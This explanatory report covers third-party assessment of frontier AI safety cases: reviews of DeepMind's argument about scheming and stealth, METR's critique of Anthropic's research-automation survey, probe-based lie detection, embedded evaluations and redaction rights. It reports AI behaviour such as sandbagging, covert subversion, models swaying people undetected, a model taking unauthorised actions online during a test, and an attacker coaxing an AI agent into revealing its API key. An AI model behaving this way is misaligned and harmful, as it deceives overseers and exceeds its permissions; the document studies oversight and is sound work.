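These gaps affected the substance of the case. DeepMind had written that the model was for "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It had described three threats (sabotage of code, research and decisions) but had not rated their likelihood or severity. The missing system model mattered most for the tests. According to the reviewers, DeepMind had tested only one of the 11 components, the language model itself. A model that does badly on a test of situational awareness may do better in deployment, where its instructions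 describe its surroundings and it can retrieve information from earlier sessions.

The reviewers did not know whether DeepMind had these documents and kept them private or had never written them. They were also unsure whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, which is demanding for a research paper, and acknowledged that its shortcomings reflected the state of the whole field.

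#### What they found anyway

The reviewers still listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already pointed out. They found most of the others by reading the published argument closely. For instance, the main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but the supporting argument covered only harm through scheming.

Many of the tests also overlapped. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on one problem, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. DeepMind also acknowledged that it had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

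Another weakness was the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which DeepMind concluded that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this premise as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph. They offered counterexamples, including a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. They also cited a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million.

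These examples count against the headline claim, since nobody needed stealth to cause the damage. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about scheming, because both were accidents and someone who planted such a fault on purpose might need a lot of stealth to get it past the same checks. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the stealth and awareness that DeepMind's tests measured, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. They reached these findings in four person-months with little help from DeepMind, which was possible because the company had published its argument and its tests. Critics can find fewer problems when a company publishes less, and the reviewers worried that criticism like theirs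 could discourage developers from publishing safety cases at all.

DeepMind assumed that its oversight of AI would be at least as effective as its oversight of employees. The reviewers had reasons to doubt this, including DeepMind's own finding that models could sway people's decisions in 35 to 56 percent of trials without detection. But they could not determine whether it was true without knowing who checks the model's work and who can shut it down. They also spent time building substitutes for the missing documents. With closer contact, they wrote, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the documents before going further.

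#### What they ask developers to supply

The reviewers want developers to present a safety case as a structured argument and to state which decision it supports, which version of the system it covers, where it is weakest and what evidence would overturn its conclusion. For each test, reviewers need the prompts and tools, the pass mark and the reason for choosing it, and any measures against sandbagging. They also need the documents missing from the DeepMind case, targets for reducing risk and an estimate of the risk that remains. Ideally, reviewers would run tests themselves. If they can't, the developer should at least show them sample logs, monitoring output and examples of failures or near misses.

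Little of this long list concerns how the developer trained the model, so most of it would not help a rival. Some items are still sensitive, and the reviewers accept that developers may need to restrict details such as the layout of internal computer systems, how monitors work and proprietary tests. In that case, they want the developer to state that the evidence exists, explain what it contributes to the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. An assessor who knows that a hazard analysis exists and which claim depends on it can at least mark that claim as unsupported and ask to see the document.

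### A survey known from its summary

In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. The main evidence in this safety case was a summary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the case in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026).

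Most of Anthropic's tests of how well its models work on their own had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The company reported that none of the participants believed the model met that threshold.

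Anthropic gave METR more than it gave the public, including the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research. The questions showed that the survey summary was weak evidence, because the lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic could have reported the same result even if all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40 percent. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent or letting people enter any figure.

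The summary also left out how Anthropic reached unanimity. Five of the 16 employees had initially given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of these conversations. It also learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was therefore 15 answers below 50 percent after follow-up and one missing answer, which Anthropic had counted as a no.

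METR also questioned the wording, because one table included a question about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". It doubted whether employees can judge how much AI affects their work, since its own earlier trials had made it sceptical of such surveys. It also did not accept that ruling out full automation was enough, because research could still speed up dangerously if AI did all the experiments and engineering while people only set the direction.

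METR's summary of the original review lists the miscounted answer as a significant problem with the information Anthropic provided. METR dropped that complaint from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording, but it kept four significant criticisms of the reasoning. A more accurate summary of the survey would not have fixed those, because the survey itself was weak evidence. However, METR took some of the private information Anthropic shared, including its account of the mistakes Opus 4.6 makes, as further evidence that the risk was low.

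METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. If METR had seen only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of research. Someone assessing a model before its release wouldn't have that record of public use, so a weak summary would leave a much bigger gap in their evidence.

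### How much access an audit needs

METR's extra access was to documents, but much of the wider debate is about access to the model itself, and whether an assessor can do a proper job with only black-box access. An assessor with black-box access can send the model inputs and see its outputs, but nothing else. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues published a paper titled *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*. Others at the time regarded black-box access as a necessary minimum or thought the answer depended on the question under study.

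Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in the DeepMind review that a test of behaviour can't distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has it and doesn't use it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. This evidence shows that black-box access is too little, but not how much access regulators should require or vendors should offer.

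In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this by training a small neural network, which they call a probe, to do the assessor's job. They varied three resources: access, which ranged from the model's final output to its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation); data, measured by the number of queries; and compute, measured by the size of the probe. They ran every combination 64 times and drew curves connecting combinations that performed equally well. If a curve connects a combination with many queries and little access to one with few queries and a lot of access, the assessor can substitute one resource for the other.

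In one task, which used 1,650 small classifiers, the probe estimated a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because an assessor with black-box access can already see the outputs that determine the gap.

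Access mattered far more when the probe had to catch a cheating developer, who sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input, chosen so that the answer looked plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how well it separated manipulated answers from honest ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the final prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added another 0.05. An assessor who suspects a vendor of doctoring results but sees only final predictions can't make up for the missing access with extra queries.

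The remaining task was to detect lies told by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to the layer nearest the output scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for one trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layers. A probe with both that layer and the 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

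These scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on, in which the model was told to deceive. On other kinds, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure gives an answer it would not normally choose, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More access and more data sometimes made the results worse, probably because the probe learned the peculiarities of its training examples. Full access to a vendor's model therefore does not guarantee that assessors can detect its lies.

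The method's assumptions limit how far the results apply. Unlike a real assessor, Goyal and colleagues had full access to every model and knew the right answers. Their scores are lower bounds on what an assessor could achieve, since another method might do better with the same resources. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and the language models came from a benchmark instead of a real deployment.

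The experiments also left out documentation and logs, which Goyal and colleagues say their framework could include. The reviewers of DeepMind and Anthropic lacked these records. An assessor could not learn who supervises Gemini at Google by querying the model, or how Anthropic's employees answered a survey by inspecting the internals of Opus 4.6. The vendor would have to provide that information.

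Vendors and assessors can use these results to negotiate access when the question is about the model's behaviour. A vendor that will not open its model to a fairness audit can offer more queries instead and lose little. For lie detection, it could show an assessor only the layer nearest the output, under a contract or in a secure room. That would have worked for three of the four language models. The probe for the fourth, a Mistral model, kept improving with access to deeper layers, so an assessor would need some evidence that one layer was enough for the model being assessed.

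## Giving assessors confidential access

An assessor can study a vendor's records without publishing them. Financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and hired security testers all see confidential material under contract. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI companies should give outside experts access on similar terms. They say that many details that matter for safety should not be made public, and that only experts could interpret them anyway.

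### Contracts, clean teams and secure rooms

Confidential access usually starts with a non-disclosure agreement. It lets the vendor sue an assessor who leaks, but it can't prevent the leak, and some leaks are hard to prove. An assessor who reads a list of failed experiments can't forget it. If that person later joins a rival and steers a project away from repeating one of them, the vendor may never find out. An agreement can also leave the public with little information about the assessment. METR has said that nobody should describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit, partly because it did all of it under non-disclosure agreements.

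Competing companies that plan to merge have a similar problem. The buyer wants to see the other company's prices and contracts before it pays, but the two will still be competitors if the deal falls through, and antitrust law restricts what they can share until it closes. They often appoint a clean team, a small group of outside advisers or staff who have no part in setting prices. The team studies the sensitive files and passes on only its conclusions. It may work in a clean room, which can be a physical room or an online folder where people can read documents but not copy them.

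Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, in which the vendor shares certain information with only part of the assessor's team, at the vendor's office and under a strict agreement. For example, two members of a team of six could read the cut-off score in a vendor's filtering recipe, check a sample of pages on either side of it, and tell their colleagues what share of the dangerous pages the filter catches. The others could use that figure in the safety case without learning the cut-off, but they couldn't check the figure themselves, so the two members with access need the right expertise.

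A secure room lets the vendor see what the assessor looks at. The vendor could use a log of searches on its computer to learn which weakness the assessor suspects, then fix only that one. The assessor may also have to work without its usual software. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, negotiated over this before agreeing to work inside OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use some of their own tools and tests there.

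Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI model could read material too sensitive to show any outsider and report a summary or an analysis. No outsider would then see the material itself, but the assessor would have to trust the model, which the vendor may well have built.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

A vendor can give assessors more access when a model poses more risk. Black-box access and a little documentation may be enough for a minor update to a familiar model, while a new model with dangerous abilities may call for comprehensive records and access to its weights. Brundage and colleagues also list information about the company itself, such as its allocation of computing power, records of its safety decisions and interviews with its staff.

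The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They differ mainly in how much the assessor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the assessor relies on | What the audit can establish | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, as the best of current practice |
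| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | Risks across all the relevant systems and processes | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to do without the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the assessor about anything significant | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, by which they mean systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the frontier.

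If a vendor says it filtered weapons material out of its training data, an assessor at AAL-1 might test the model and read whatever filtering record the vendor supplied. At AAL-2, the assessor might also interview the engineers who ran the filter and compare the record with internal logs. Either assessor could still miss a forged log. Until someone works out how to do an AAL-4 audit, every safety case that relies on a vendor's records has an open defeater, the possibility that the vendor is lying. Assessors can make that less likely by checking sources against each other, but most will have to accept the residual risk.

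### How METR protects vendors' secrets

A vendor that opens its files also has to trust the assessor's security. In February 2026, METR described its precautions in unusual detail. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", and starts the names of documents and chat channels with the level so that nobody has to remember it. Information about unreleased models is among the most restricted, and only the researchers directly involved may know what such a model can do, when METR will test it or which company made it.

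METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call its maker the "playful-panda lab". For each evaluation, METR makes a copy of its testing code that only the people on that evaluation can open. Nobody else at METR can send the model a question or see its answers, which limits what an intruder or a disloyal employee could take.

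Many of the rules deal with ordinary carelessness. A meeting title on the screen outside a conference room can reveal who a client is. Confirming that METR doesn't have access to one model can reveal that it does have access to another. METR also uses the policy to warn staff about betting on prediction markets on subjects they may have inside knowledge of. New employees get one-to-one training in which a colleague asks them awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses to learn from them.

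Under one of these rules, METR's staff may use only public information when they comment on AI companies outside official communications. They should also avoid sweeping statements, such as saying that no laboratory is close to a certain capability. A researcher who has seen something alarming therefore can't hint at it in an interview, and the public depends on what METR's official reports can include.

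#### Two attacks in 2026

On 31 August 2026, METR disclosed two attacks on its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that attackers probed METR's public infrastructure in May. In the other attack, someone stole an API key, a code that lets software use a company's models, and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. The models' developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR did not lose that money.

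The theft took little skill. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that METR thinks the attacker searched recently registered websites for ones that mentioned language models or agents and looked quickly built with AI. The attacker then asked an AI agent on METR's site for its key and set up a way to get back in. METR didn't notice the extra usage because its experiments normally use so much.

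METR found no evidence that either attacker had reached sensitive information. This is only partly reassuring, because the thief seems to have wanted free computing, and someone looking for a vendor's secrets might have searched harder. The three weeks are more worrying. In February, METR had described a system that watches for signs of compromise and escalates any alert left unresolved for 12 hours, but this doesn't help if a theft triggers no alert. A vendor could reduce this risk by limiting spending on each key and doing its own monitoring for unusual use.

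The attacks are weak evidence of whether assessors will keep secrets when they change jobs. Codenames and separate copies of code limit how many people know a secret, but those people still know it after they leave.

### Working inside the vendor

Even an assessor who sees everything on one visit may soon be out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. Such changes are easier to notice in an embedded assessment, where outsiders work within the company with access close to that of its staff.

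OpenAI briefly gave outside assessors this kind of access in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. That may be enough time to investigate one incident, but it is hardly enough to learn how a company makes decisions.

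Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators can see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about the risk.

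EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six company equipment, desks in its offices and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. METR presumably can't open files that those teams can't open. Dmytro Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report for InternetUA, writes that Anthropic also encourages employees to talk to the six as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information.

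Internal tools are useful partly because companies rarely use a model on its own. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in remarks reported by EconoTimes that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An outsider who tests only the model may therefore underestimate what the vendor's staff can do with it. Much of that software is proprietary, but an embedded assessor can try it without taking a copy away.

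#### OpenAI's narrower version

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Transluce; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out, the team will examine four claims about "subversion", meaning a model secretly working against its developers:

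- OpenAI's training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones and copies saved partway through training. It will also provide relevant training data, records of changes it made during training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. Defining the work by claims makes confidential access easier to negotiate, because both sides can ask what evidence a claim needs and leave out unrelated secrets. But assessors may not look for dangers that no claim covers.

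Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December and covers a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff can read selected tests and safety case documents, as well as the models' raw chains of thought (the unedited notes a model writes while working on a problem). They can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

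In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

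OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the access covered the tools and models that matter most for the claims under examination. This is a reasonable defence of Apollo's project, which has a defined subject. But an assessor would learn from casual conversations and messages that a test was rushed or that engineers distrust a monitor, and it is hard to request a document without knowing that it exists. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but should also say that it falls short of what Altman promised.

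The list of approved employees helps the people on it, who know they may talk to Apollo and can point to the list if a manager objects. But if an employee who isn't on the list contacts Apollo because they think a manager has hidden a bad test result, Apollo has to tell OpenAI about the contact before hearing the details. An agreement could avoid this by letting any employee report a safety concern to the assessor in private, while still requiring approval for conversations about how the company trains its models.

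### What leak prevention costs

AI companies fear that embedded assessors could take secrets to rivals, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). One of them said that two measures under discussion would let company employees observe the assessors as they worked and bar assessors embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

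A company observer might stop an assessor from photographing a screen, but not from remembering what was on it. The observer's presence could also make the assessment much less independent. An engineer is less likely to admit that a safety test was rushed when someone from the company is listening, and the observer also learns what the assessor suspects. A log of the files that assessors open would deter copying with less harm to independence, because no one from the company would need to sit in on their conversations.

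The ban on simultaneous work addresses a more plausible risk, that an assessor who has seen one laboratory's solution to a problem may accidentally reveal it to another by asking why engineers there do things differently. But working with several companies also makes assessors better at their job, because someone who has seen four companies' monitoring systems can tell when a fifth company's system is unusually weak. Between February and March 2026, for example, METR examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which provided its most capable internal models.

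The burden of the bar depends on whether it applies to individuals or to whole organisations. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies evidently accept that one organisation can serve two rivals. If the bar applies to individuals, METR has to keep two separate teams, which is a heavy demand in a field where a whole embedded team is six people. If it applied to whole organisations, each laboratory would have to find its own assessor, and some would end up with inexperienced ones.

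Vendors can also ask for a cooling-off period, during which an assessor may not take a job at a competitor. OpenAI's protocols include one, and Brundage and colleagues recommend such periods for moves in both directions between industry and auditing. The delay reduces the risk from what assessors remember, because an AI company's technical secrets lose value as the field advances. But it also makes assessment work less attractive to people AI companies would like to hire.

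### Independence

An assessor with excellent access may still be reluctant to use it. An independent assessor can reach an unwelcome conclusion without losing income, future access or friends. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Financial ties are easier to check than other threats to independence.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for independent outside evaluations. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and apply a policy on conflicts of interest. Transluce's policy bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they, their spouse or their dependants have a significant financial interest in that developer. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers and accepts no money that gives a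 funder control over what it publishes. It is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

The policy also shows how hard it is to avoid industry money. In 2025, Transluce received nothing from AI companies, but unconditional donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees made up 32 percent of its revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6 percent. An organisation that gets nearly a third of its income from one company's staff could still expect some of them to give less after a harsh report. The policy requires Transluce to disclose these proportions but does not cap them, so readers have to judge whether they are too high.

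Larger assessors raise a different concern. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Accenture presumably depends less on any single AI company than a small nonprofit does, but it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits if they trust AI.

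Vendors also choose their assessors. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who will work on its premises, which it can justify as a security check but could also use to keep out a critic. An assessor can also become close to a vendor. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz, who thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms so that vendors can't shop for a lenient assessor, and urge research into ways of paying assessors that don't leave them dependent on the companies they examine.

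#### The argument over METR

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

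METR's record offers some evidence of its independence. In its May review, METR caught a miscounted answer in Anthropic's employee survey and judged the published evidence inadequate. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. A captured assessor would probably have been gentler. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. This is weaker evidence of independence because the finding might please an investor, even though it alarmed people who worry about AI.

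Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. METR can describe a problem publicly, if its agreement allows, but it can't order Anthropic to fix one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

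### Two disputes over voluntary access

Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. The news caused fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models. British users face a model's risks whether or not their government has tested it, and a company that can choose among governments could favour the least demanding one.

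A vendor also has reasons to be selective. Each additional tester adds a risk that a secret, or the model itself, will leak. Testing can cause harm too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. A vendor might reasonably want to agree on safer test conditions before handing over another model, although nothing shows that this was Anthropic's reason.

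The refusal did not end Anthropic's relationship with the institute. On 4 December, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee that the company valued the work and looked forward to continuing it. White (2026) was writing to refuse the committee an unredacted copy of METR's November report. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report, but that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. His argument is good as far as trade secrets go, since a committee of MPs doesn't compete with Anthropic, though the company could still ask how the committee would keep the document safe. In both cases Anthropic decided who could see what, and a vendor with something to hide could have refused in the same way.

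## Who controls what assessors publish

METR had already published the report that Anthropic refused to show the committee of MPs, but with much of its evidence removed. The terms of METR's access let Anthropic decide which facts METR could publish. People often call any such power "editorial control", although it can take quite different forms.

Suppose an assessor writes that a vendor's filter missed 4 percent of the dangerous pages because the vendor had chosen a cut-off score of 0.8, and concludes that the evidence doesn't support the vendor's claim about weapons knowledge. A vendor with a right of veto can block the report. A vendor with a right to redact can remove the 0.8, and perhaps the 4 percent, but must leave the conclusion as written. A vendor with a right to edit conclusions could change "doesn't support" to "partly supports". The assessor may also have the right to tell readers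 that the vendor removed something and whether the conclusions depend on it, in a statement METR calls a redaction summary.

In practice, the vendor's rights overlap. A vendor that can't change the assessor's conclusion can still weaken it by removing supporting evidence, such as the 4 percent figure, which leaves readers no reason to believe it. A veto can also influence a report that the vendor never blocks, since an assessor may leave out a harsh sentence for fear of losing the whole report.

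### What a redaction summary adds

If a vendor can redact an assessor's report, readers may be unable to tell whether a serious finding was removed. Allowing the assessor to mention redactions can help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose assessors find a serious problem in 100 of 1,000 assessments, and vendors redact it in 80. In the other 900 there is no serious problem, but vendors redact harmless trade secrets in 270. The public then sees 980 reports that mention no serious problem. If assessors can mention redactions, readers can distinguish the 350 redacted reports, which include all 80 with a hidden problem, from the 630 that had nothing removed.

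| What the assessor tells readers | Reports that mention no serious problem | Reports that hide one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about redactions | 980 | 80 (8%) |
| The vendor removed nothing | 630 | 0 |
| The vendor removed something | 350 | 80 (23%) |
| The vendor removed something, but the conclusions don't depend on it | 270 | 0 |
| The vendor removed something that the conclusions depend on | 80 | 80 (100%) |

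Without any statement, readers have to treat all 980 reports with the same mild suspicion. Knowing that a vendor redacted something helps only a little, because most of the vendors that redact in this example are protecting ordinary secrets. It helps much more if the assessor can also say whether the redactions matter, which need not reveal a secret. Honest vendors benefit too, because the 270 that removed only harmless details are no longer under suspicion. But readers still have to trust the assessor's judgement of what matters, and assessors can apply a strict or lenient standard.

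### METR's terms since 2025

METR has worked with Anthropic and other companies on several sets of terms.

| Publication | What the vendor could do | What the vendor did | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, review of Anthropic's pilot risk report | Redact its own risk report | Made small redactions and marked each one | Which ones mattered, and whether they were justified |
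| May 2026, Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Redact or anonymise its information, or leave without notice, but not veto the report | Removed some supporting detail | Only those that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
| October 2026, review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Redacted nothing | That there were none |
| November 2026, assessment of AI research at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information, but not veto the report | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | Whether the findings depended on them, with a list of important evidence |

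METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is the earliest of these and the best example of redaction working well. Anthropic gave METR its risk report both with and without redactions and asked METR to comment publicly on the difference. METR considered what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether the company had balanced its own interests fairly against society's, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report.

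Anthropic redacted details of how it filters training data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR agreed that competitors could plausibly have used these details, and thought that publishing them would have done little for safety or transparency and might even have done some harm. Because Anthropic marked each redaction and METR confirmed that it had, readers could be fairly sure that the rest of the text was intact.

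Only the redactions about differences between models affected METR's view of the report's claims. Anthropic had privately estimated the increase in effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing, from earlier models to Claude Opus 4. METR thought the estimate should stay private but recommended publishing a summary, and Anthropic's final version said the company had given METR the figure. Based on the published evidence, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 was very low, but its agreement about the later Opus 4.1 relied on redacted information. A reader who doubts METR's judgement can therefore check the first conclusion against the published evidence and disregard the second.

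The review also shows why a vendor should see a draft. An earlier version listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed problems in its own report. The vendor needs only a right to comment for this, not a right to edit.

#### Silent exit

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR gave each company a private report and asked it to approve the non-public information it was willing to release. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve, and sent them a draft as notice a week before publication. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval.

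But until a company approved the release of any of its information, it could leave the project without any announcement. In one way this is worse for readers than a veto. A veto would have stopped the whole report, and people who knew about the project might have asked what happened to it. After a silent exit, the report would appear without the company and seem complete. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed to the end, so the right to leave may have changed nothing, though it may have persuaded a nervous company to join.

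METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested. It also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and trying not to invite comparisons between the companies. Its redaction summary covered only material important to its conclusions, so readers weren't told when other details that would have supported its main claims were removed. Each of these choices is defensible, but they mean that an assessor with full formal rights to publish can still soften a report.

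#### Promises and negotiations

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that the findings could reveal trade secrets. Another person who knew about past dealings said that arguments and redactions can follow when a trade secret is also evidence about a model's risk.

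The promises and the negotiating position conflict less than they appear to, because Amodei's promise covered key findings, and a company can leave every finding unchanged while removing the evidence behind it. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

A review published on 20 October was still subject to the old terms because Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before that announcement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. They made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but did not change their conclusions. They called the review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report.

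This comparison suggests that a vendor's formal rights poorly predict how much the public will learn. Anthropic held the strongest rights in October and removed nothing. Two weeks later it had no veto, yet it removed most of the best evidence from a much deeper investigation. An assessor who sees more of a vendor's secrets has more to redact, so better access can produce a report with more gaps.

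### The November assessment

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better ones could advance faster than anyone can test the results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held around 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

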